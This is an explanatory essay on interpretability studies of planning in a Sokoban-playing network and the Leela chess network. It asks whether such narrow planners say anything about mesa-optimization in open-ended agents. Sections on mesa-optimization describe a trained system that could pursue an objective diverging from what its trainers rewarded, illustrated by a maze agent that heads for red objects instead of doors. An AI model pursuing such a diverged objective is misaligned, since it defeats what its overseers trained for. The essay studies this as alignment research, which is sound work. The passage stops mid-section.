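# Does planning found in game-playing neural networks tell us about open-ended AI agents?

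## What is being extrapolated, and to what?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target square. The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Good play therefore seems to require planning, which means choosing a move based on the moves that will follow it. Researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to play the game by reward alone, without writing any planning procedure into it. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) reports that the network still behaved in several ways like a planning program. For instance, it solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

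Later studies examined the network's internal workings. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a replica with 1.29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found that its internal state encodes pushes it has yet to make, and that editing this stored plan changes its play. Some of the same researchers, at the research organisation FAR.AI, drew a larger conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They present the network as a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained model that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it.

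Much of the concern about mesa-optimizers involves open-ended agents, which are AI systems that pursue varied tasks in settings where nobody fixed the rules, states and goals in advance. Examples would be an agent that writes software for clients or one that runs a business. Whether a box-pushing network tells us anything about such agents is in dispute. The FAR.AI forum post *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) offers the network as a model organism, a small system in which to study something that researchers expect in larger ones. Erik Jenner, who led a similar study of a chess network, is more doubtful. He told Filan (2024), in *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that his findings were unusually clean because chess is such a simple domain, and that planning inside a language model might look quite different. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves consider it unresolved whether modern AI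 agents internally optimize a goal.

### Four ways to find one chess move

Part of the dispute is about what words mean, and a chess position from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) helps define them. Black's king is in the corner, on h8. White's only winning move is knight to g6, which puts the king in check. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, because White's queen covers g8, the square the king would otherwise move to. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, the king's column, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A program could find the knight move in quite different ways.

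The network could use a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without working through consequences. For example, the rule might be to put the knight on g6 when the enemy king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, 2024), a chess player suggested that the network works by recognising such multi-move patterns, and said that a practised human would play the move instantly for the same reason.

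Look-ahead means representing moves along at least one future line of play and using them to choose the present move. A network with look-ahead would represent the rook's later arrival on h4 and play the knight move because of it. The definition includes both computation that works backward from the checkmate and computation that works forward from the knight move. Jenner told Filan that his experiments do not distinguish the two.

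Planning requires somewhat more. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To plan in the chess position, the program would have to put together the knight move, the capture and the rook move, check whether Black could spoil the sequence, and only then move the knight.

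Search, finally, means considering several candidate plans, evaluating each and picking the best. Here the program would also follow other first moves, and would choose the knight because its line ended best. A program can look ahead without searching. For example, it might follow one promising line, find it bad, and fall back on a safe move by rule of thumb. Jenner and colleagues therefore claimed only look-ahead for their network, although *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) has since provided evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence of moves.

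All of these programs play the same move here, but they may play different moves when the position changes. Suppose Black also has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. A program using a rule learned without any example of a blocked checkmate would still play the knight move. A program that worked through the line could find the block, even if it had never met that arrangement of pieces. The mechanism therefore matters for extrapolation, because it affects what a system will do in situations that its training did not cover. Jenner answered, reasonably, that the boundary is not sharp, since learned rules can be more or less general and lie on a continuous range from a memorised pattern to a general algorithm. The terms name regions of that range. A narrow planner is a network trained on one game that represents future moves internally and uses them to choose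 its next move. It must use look-ahead but need not use search.

The concept of search has unclear boundaries. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that nearly everyone counts the standard tree-search algorithms as search, but people disagree about evolution by natural selection. When humans search, they often don't list candidate solutions. A chess player may look for threats, each of which rules out many plans at once, and a researcher who inspected the player's thoughts for a list of candidate moves could miss the search altogether.

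Planning can also be defined either by mechanism or by behaviour. Guez and colleagues chose behaviour. They asked how to describe a network that imitated a planning process almost perfectly without containing an explicit model, and proposed testing whether a network generalizes easily to new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more thinking time. This definition suits an engineer comparing game players, but it is less useful for predicting other systems, because a large enough stock of heuristics might pass the same tests.

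### Reading a plan from inside a network

A policy network takes a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine adds a hand-written tree search, which the researchers switched off, so any look-ahead they found had to happen in the network's single pass over the board.

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a network by reward alone, with no built-in model of how actions change the environment. The Sokoban network was trained this way. After an action, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed with the reward the network had predicted. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make the action more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. Model-based systems such as DeepMind's MuZero instead run a search algorithm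 over a transition model, which represents how each action changes the environment's state. Model-free training doesn't supply a transition model, but a network may still learn one, or parts of one.

Researchers often begin studying what a network has learned by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations for one Sokoban square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. A probe can mislead because it may work out the answer itself instead of reading one the network has already computed. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the picture of the board alone, and Jenner's group trained theirs on a copy of the chess network with random parameters.

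Even a probe that passes this check shows only a correlation. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that seems to detect king safety in a chess network but may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with king safety. Jenner told Filan that if he had only had the probe, he would have been worried about any claim about how the network works.

A causal intervention goes further, by changing an internal activation or weight to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the chess work the researchers ran the network on a position and on a slightly altered version, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original, and measured how far the preferred move lost probability. In the Sokoban work Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that would bring a probe to report a different plan. If h stands for the activations,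 p for the direction that the probe reads and α for the reading they wanted, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If changing a network's stored plan makes it carry out the new plan, the stored plan was guiding it. Worse performance after an edit is much weaker evidence. When Jenner's group subtracted a probe's direction from the chess network's activations, play often got worse, but arbitrary changes could do similar harm. Interventions are persuasive when they produce a specific, predicted effect that comparable edits elsewhere do not.

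### Mesa-optimization

The vocabulary for the alignment side of the question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Results alone do not make a system an optimizer. For example, a person optimized the design of a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

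Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible parameter settings for those that score well. The base objective is what training rewards. In the Sokoban experiments, the network gained ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it placed on a target, and lost one point for each box it removed from a target and a tenth of a point for every step. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and what it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective produced good scores during training, not one a programmer wrote, and it may differ from the base objective. Inner alignment means that the two objectives agree.

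Their illustration is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective gives it one point for reaching a door, and in training every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn exactly the same reward, and training cannot tell them apart. Now put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the blue doors, in which case its objective has held up. It may instead go, just as skilfully, to the red objects, and then its competence has carried over while its objective has come apart from the one its trainers rewarded. (It may also simply get lost.)

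Look-ahead does not by itself meet this definition, which requires both search and an explicit objective. Jenner noted in his LessWrong post that a chess network could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* asked what showed that the Sokoban network was searching, since extra time might just let it analyse the current board more thoroughly. In the 2024 paper behind that post, Taufeeque and colleagues considered their probe results conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search, though they thought the network's behaviour suggested search. The 2025 paper bases its stronger claim on a more detailed account of the mechanism and a looser definition, under which a mesa-optimizer is an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

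In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization to occur mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed. They thought that producing it in a system of the day would probably require an artificial set-up, and that it would be hard to tell whether the attempt had succeeded, because people could see little of what happened inside a network and the word "optimizer" was imprecise. They offered theoretical considerations instead of examples. A real example in a small network would therefore be valuable. Researchers could take apart a mesa-optimizer of about a million parameters, locate its objective and watch how training shaped it, none of which they can easily do with a frontier model. But the 2019 expectation is also a reason for caution, because a small network that meets a loosened definition may lack the features that made mesa-optimization in more advanced systems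 worrying.

### Three senses of "generalize"

People who ask whether these findings generalize may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether the same network still plans in new conditions of its own game, such as a larger Sokoban board or an unfamiliar type of chess position. The second is whether the same kind of mechanism exists in other systems, especially language-model agents. The third is whether what researchers learn about alignment from a narrow planner, either about its objectives or about methods for finding and changing them, also holds for an open-ended agent.

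Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If the Sokoban network coped with boards of any size, the reason might be that it applies the same small computation at every square of the grid. That suits a game whose moves have local effects very well, but a system that works on text may have no equivalent. Conversely, learned planning could be common across many kinds of network and still fail in each of them as soon as inputs stopped resembling the training data.

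Even robust and widespread planning would not settle the question about alignment. The maze agent plans equally well whether it heads for doors or for red things, so we cannot tell which objective it has from how it finds its route. Jenner conceded that his chess results would not have shown whether the network was really trying to win or was pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning. Two systems could share a planning mechanism but have acquired their objectives in quite different ways. Training may fail to distinguish two objectives regardless of how a system plans, so the same problem could arise in an open-ended agent whose internal workings looked nothing like those of a game player.

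Each of these extrapolations needs different evidence. Researchers can test a network in new conditions of its game by running it there. To support a claim about shared mechanism, they have to examine the internals of the other systems. For alignment, they would have to identify an objective in both kinds of system, or at least show that a method that works on one also works on the other.

Chess and Sokoban differ from the open world in three ways that matter here. Their rules are fixed, a single reward defines success, and they can be simulated perfectly, meaning that anyone who knows the rules can compute exactly what a move will do. An agent that writes software or runs a business may work under none of these conditions.

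## How does a network trained on Sokoban plan?

The most detailed account of a narrow planner is of a network that plays small Sokoban levels. Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves an eight-by-eight area for the player, four boxes and four targets. A box in a corner can never be moved out, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Bush and colleagues note that the game is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that, as boards grow, it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

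Irreversible mistakes greatly reduce the total reward. A player gets 1 point for each box placed and 10 for completing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. Placing each of the four boxes once and finishing in 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels, therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. A player who places three boxes, traps the fourth and reaches the 120-step limit gets 3 − 12 = −9. These totals ignore the 3% discount that training applies to rewards for each step of delay. A few wasted steps lower the score far less than one push that traps a box. The step penalty was even smaller in the original experiments of Guez and colleagues, at 0.01 per step.

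### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues called their design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its working state is a stack of maps of the board, called channels, each of which holds one number for every square. A convolutional layer updates the maps by computing each square's new number from the old numbers in the three-by-three block around it. The layer uses the same set of weights, called a kernel, at every square.

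The version that later researchers studied, DRC(3,3), has three such layers with 32 channels each, and it runs the whole stack three times before every move. Each run is a tick. If f stands for one tick, s for the state and i for the encoded picture of the board, the state at move t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

After the third tick, a small fully connected network turns the maps into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward. The design suits a board game because each square has its own place in the state.

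The state also carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. It doesn't need to remember earlier boards, because Sokoban hides nothing from the player. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, measured how much the carried state helps. They trained related networks that run their layers only once per move, some with a carried state and some without. At the largest of their three computing budgets, the best two-layer networks solved 98.5% of test levels with the carried state and 52.9% without it. Extra depth made up much of the difference, as 16-layer networks without a carried state solved 93.0%.

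Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) on 900,000 levels for about two billion steps. It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of "medium" levels, a harder set that Guez and colleagues built from levels that a weaker network had failed ten times. The network cannot have reached these scores by memorising solutions, because the test levels are new to it. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.

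### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues measured the benefit of extra time by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. In the replica, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

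The extra time mainly prevented greedy pushes. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them, and this could block the rest of the solution. The gain from waiting shows that the network needs several passes to reach a good answer, but not what those passes compute. The number of thinking steps a level needed did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

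The network also gains planning time without help from researchers. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and argue that training favoured it because it gives the network time to plan before making an irreversible push.

Several of their experiments support this. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps. When they forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving.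 The smaller the penalty, the more often waiting replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on both hardly changed. Some cycles remained in every test, so a minority are probably accidental.

Probes gave a more direct check. At the start of a cycle, the plan that a probe read from the network predicted later play less accurately than at comparable moments outside cycles, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false predictions) of 51% against 68%. During cycles, the score then rose about 60% faster per step. On levels too hard for greedy play, the same kind of probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened, which shows how far ahead the plan extends.

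### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately, for 250 million steps. Besides their probes for box pushes, they trained probes to predict from which direction the player will next step onto each square. Each probe of either kind used the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square to predict one of five answers, the four directions or "never", and needed only 160 parameters. Giving a probe the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved it, so the network evidently stores its prediction about a square at that square's place in the state.

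When the probes' answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, tick by tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. A box in that corridor would have cut the player off from another box and from the side it needed to push from. Within a few ticks, a longer, workable route replaced it. In other levels, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target, and later ticks redirected one of them. These are selected examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, but the plan also became steadily more accurate during five thinking steps when averaged over 1,000 ordinary episodes. Anokhin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied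 these probes to their own networks. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves.

To test whether the plan controls the player, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the activations at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For the player's own path, edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For a box's path, they succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits. The box result was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with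 31.5% for random edits.

These levels offered the network a ready alternative, which makes redirection easier. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on positions from the hard levels. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed the push as intended in 49.3% of attempts. Edits that would have trapped the box immediately tended to fail. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the player's predicted path succeeded much less often, at 7.1% on the first measure and 20.7% on the second. The network therefore seems to plan the boxes' moves first and derive the player's path from them.

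Bush and colleagues also compared networks saved at different points in the first 50 million training steps. The more accurately a probe could read a plan from a saved network, the more that network gained from thinking steps. This links the internal plan to the behaviour that had first suggested planning, although both could improve independently with training.

### Path channels

Probes show that a plan is present, but not how the network builds it. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights as well as its activations. They began by inspecting all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will move right.

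| Group of channels | Number | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave each square |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | The next move, marked at the player's square |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The next move, copied to every square |
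| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps from about ten to fifty ahead. This split lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, the second push stays in a long-term channel while the first is pending. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

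### How a path grows and retreats

The network's first layers detect boxes and targets and start paths at them by activating path channels in the adjacent squares. This creates a short segment leading away from each box and another leading into each target.

Kernels between the path channels then lengthen the stubs. When the "right" channel has a high value on one square, a forward kernel raises its value on the next square to the right, where the push would move the box. A backward kernel raises the value on the square to the left, where the box would have been before a push to the right. Other kernels handle turns, for instance by passing activity from the "right" channel to the "down" channel. Their weights are smaller, so a path normally goes straight until something stops it. The network learned all these kernels from reward alone, and they amount to part of a transition model because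 they encode how a push changes a box's position.

Paths have to stop growing at walls, targets and boxes, so the network adds negative values to the path channels there, which cancel the activity that would otherwise spread past them. The negative values also remove bad paths. An extension kernel multiplies its input by a positive weight, so a positive value strengthens the neighbouring square and a negative value weakens it. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value at the blocked end spreads back square by square, and the path fades from that end.

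The researchers traced this process on a larger level they had designed. A path growing backwards from the target came to a junction, where the kernels favoured going straight on. It later turned at one wall and reached a dead end at another. The negative value from the second wall spread back along the path and weakened it until, at the junction, the other branch became active. This branch then met the path growing from the box, completing a correct plan. When the researchers forced the values at the dead end to be positive, the path did not weaken and the plan went straight through the wall.

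They repeated the intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan next to a square with a negative value had suddenly lost more than half its strength. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to negative values in short-term channels having other uses too, such as settling competition between paths. That is plausible, but the evidence for backtracking is still much stronger for distant parts of a plan than for the next few moves.

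### Two equally good paths

Competition between paths is easiest to follow in an example from the 2025 paper. A box has to reach a target below it and to its right. It can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. The paper numbers steps and ticks from zero, so step 0, tick 1 is the second time the network runs its layers.

At step 0, tick 1, parts of both routes are already visible. The first layers have marked squares near the box and near the target, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square. Over the following ticks, the straight kernels lengthen each segment and the turning kernels extend it around corners. The segments from the box and the target grow towards each other, and negative values stop them from running past the target or into obstacles.

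At step 1, tick 2, the network settles the choice on the box's square. Each short-term direction channel strengthens itself there and subtracts from the others, an arrangement that the researchers call winner-takes-all. A simplified version of the rule shows why a small lead is enough. Let d and r be the strengths of "down" and "right", a the weight with which each supports itself, and b the weight with which each suppresses the other. After one update the strengths are

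d′ = a·d − b·r and r′ = a·r − b·d

and the difference between them is d′ − r′ = (a + b)(d − r). If a + b is greater than 1, the lead grows with every update. The real network also passes these values through a function that pushes the loser towards zero. An exact tie would not last either, because in the trained network "down" supports itself slightly more strongly than "right" does.

The network therefore selects "down" on the box's square. The extension kernels carry this choice along the rest of the route, and by about step 2, tick 1, the plan (down, then right) is stable. To check that the suppression was responsible, the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active.

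The network then has to turn the plan for the box into a move by the player. The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted one square to where the player has to stand, and use their own extension kernels to extend a path from the player to the box. The local next-move channels pick out the direction at the player's current square, the pooled channels spread it across the board, and the final layers turn it into an action. When the next image arrives, the new positions of the player and the box cancel the part of the plan that the player has just carried out.

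In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, because they had found no sign that it held several plans at once or attached a value to each. In the two-path example, the network does hold two plans at once, and it has something like a value for each, since the path with the stronger activation prevails. But activation is an unusual kind of evaluation because it reflects how soon and how strongly a path connects rather than how many steps it would take. This matters for the later question of whether the network has a goal of its own. The candidate plans are also routes for single boxes, not complete solutions to the level.

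### How well tested is the account?

The researchers checked their labels by setting the stored values of chosen groups of channels to zero before each step and letting the network recompute them from the current picture. The channels could still contribute to the computation within a step, but could not carry a plan from one step to the next. On medium levels this cut the solve rate by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the 37 others. Since the first group is larger, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the same number of other channels. The 10.5% drop shows that those other channels also contribute. This test concerns where the network keeps its plan, while the evidence for how it builds the plan comes from the kernels and the more specific interventions above.

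Directly editing the box-movement channels also redirected the player, in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe on its more generous measure. The researchers take the higher success rate as evidence that the probes had mixed the true plan with channels that merely correlate with it. The margins of error overlap (2.1 and 2.5 points), so the box figures alone are weak support. The difference for the player's path is much clearer, at 53.2% against 20.7%. Edits to the pooled next-move channels succeeded 99.7% of the time, but this is less informative because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of action.

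These details all come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and searched them with an automatic labelling method. On the original network, the method's box and agent labels agreed with the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. All four new networks contained short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and the winner-takes-all pattern also appeared, though less uniformly. Training this design on this game therefore probably produces the mechanism regularly, but other designs may learn something different. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network that carries no state between moves, but nobody has worked out its algorithm in comparable detail.

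Even in the original network, 21 channels are unlabelled and some behaviour is unexplained. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The account explains how a box gets a route but not what makes the network switch between boxes. This gap is substantial because the order of pushes is often what makes a Sokoban level difficult. The researchers also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, could change which plan won for reasons unrelated to the best solution.

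## How far does a chess network look ahead, and does that decide its moves?

Researchers understand Leela Chess Zero's planning less well than the Sokoban network's, but Leela is in some ways a better test case. Its policy network is larger, with about 100 million parameters to the Sokoban network's 1.29 million, and its developers built it to win games rather than for research. A bot that used only a policy network of this kind, with no external search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

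The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model keeps a separate set of activations for each token (a word or part of a word), and Leela keeps one for each of the board's 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Every head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

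### Where to look for a future move

An earlier attempt to find planning in a chess network looked for whole board positions. The researchers trained a decoder to turn a network's activations back into boards and applied it to the middle layers of a network modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In a simple grid simulation, the method had recovered the intermediate states that a network passed through. In chess, it mostly produced the current position with pieces added or missing, apparently at random. Either the network did not plan, or it represented its plans in a form the decoder could not recover.

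Jenner's group also first considered probing for future positions. Jenner explains in a LessWrong post that this is hard because several future positions may be plausible and nobody knows how a network would represent them. Leela scores a present move from the squares it involves, so the group tested a narrower guess, that Leela also stores a future move on that move's squares. If so, in the example with the knight on g6, h4 should hold information about the rook's later move there.

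To test this, Jenner and colleagues needed positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. Many were easy to solve by pattern matching, which made early results noisy, so they discarded every puzzle that a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, could solve. Of the rest, they kept only those that the full network solved and where the opponent had one fairly obvious reply. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

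This filter made the results much cleaner, but they come from an unusual set of positions. Jenner reports that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

### From the third move back to the first

The studies count each player's turn as one move. In the example, the knight moves to g6 on the first move, the pawn captures on the second and the rook moves to h4 on the third.

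For the patching experiment, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They used the weak network again to pick a change that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weak network's. Such a change tends to spoil the tactic for a reason that simple heuristics don't capture. The researchers then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

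The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers. Both results follow from the network's design. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was often the third move's destination. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

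One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the present move. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

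Other heads may compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

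A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy from activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. Accuracy was high partly because the filtering had removed puzzles whose third move was inherently hard to predict.

These experiments follow a single line of play and do not test whether Leela compares lines. Jenner told Filan that the effects are often large where they appear, but that some puzzles show none. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17%, most effects were weaker, and the result for the layer-12 head reversed, with the other 4,095 weights mattering more than the single one. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

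### Seven moves and two lines

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines. He found signs of the fifth move and weaker signs of the seventh. The seven moves include four by the player, counting the current one, and three by the opponent. The seventh is probably close to the limit, because patching its square had only a small effect and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network did.

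How much a future move matters depends heavily on the type of position. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters least when the player moves to the square the opponent has just moved to, as in a recapture. Cruz found the same ordering for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The layer-12 head also responds to similar patterns at each depth. This head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

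Probes can read the opponent's moves from the network's activations with high accuracy, but patching the activations at those moves' squares has little direct effect when the player's moves go to different squares. The network may use this information in a more distributed way, or it may barely use it in these positions, where the opponent's reply is nearly forced.

Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares lines of play. He selected positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to a clear continuation. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all his conditions. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares lines by their later moves. These results come from small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

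Jenner told Filan about a similar, unpublished trial. In a few positions with two ways to force checkmate, his group disrupted one and the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A network that treated either line as sufficient would behave this way.

These results suggest that Leela probably takes more than one continuation into account, which is part of what search requires. They do not show that it generates candidate lines and evaluates them one by one. Two learned patterns that favor different moves could produce similar results, and Cruz accepts that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

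### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

The chess player who raised this objection under Jenner's LessWrong post argued that the experiments could not distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, even in principle. A network that only recognises the knight sacrifice as a familiar pattern must still check that the rook can reach h4, so damaging the activations on h4 would harm its play too. In the player's view, a network learns each tactic from many examples and gradually learns the conditions under which the tactic fails.

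Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary, and gave a series of intermediate cases. A network that has learned from an example that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4 might apply this only to h4, to the whole h-file, to any checkmate by a rook, or also to checkmates by a bishop. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because its attention heads seem to do the same job in many kinds of position. Cruz's later finding supports this, since a collection of separately memorised tactics would have no obvious reason to use the same head in similar ways for the third and fifth moves.

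The critic then tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games and are designed to be hard to guess. In 1,895 problems with a single winning move, Leela's first choice was right slightly more than half the time. It solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although the long ones should have been harder if it were calculating its way to checkmate. It also estimated its chance of winning at only about 40% on the checkmates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's success.

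Jenner answered that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move because it looks natural, without representing why it works. His group had used the weak network to exclude such cases. He agreed, though, that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

Later figures on filtered Lichess puzzles show a much larger gap. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek report that the network's estimate of its chance of winning averaged 63.0% on puzzles it solved and 21.6% on a set it got wrong. So in positions from real games, the network's evaluation tends to agree with its choice of move. This is evidence against the idea that it usually plays winning moves without estimating that it is likely to win. It isn't evidence against pattern recognition, because a network could learn to associate a pattern with both a move and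 a win.

The critic also proposed an experiment that might separate the two readings. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but leave one tactic out of the forced checkmate examples while keeping it in the examples of good moves. Only a network that looks ahead could still recognise a checkmate that uses this tactic, by following its own moves to the final position. Jenner doubted that the result would be so clear, because if the two outputs share most of their computation, a narrow tactic might carry over from one to the other without any look-ahead. Removing the tactic from training altogether would be a cleaner test, especially if researchers also checked whether the network used the same attention heads when it was first given positions with that tactic. This test requires control over the training data, so it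 can't be done by studying a network that is already trained.

### Forgotten puzzles

Under either reading, the mechanism may not decide the move. The experiments by Jenner's group could not settle this, because they included only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann and colleagues asked which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They used the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all layers after a given one and passes what remains to the network's normal output stage. This gives a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

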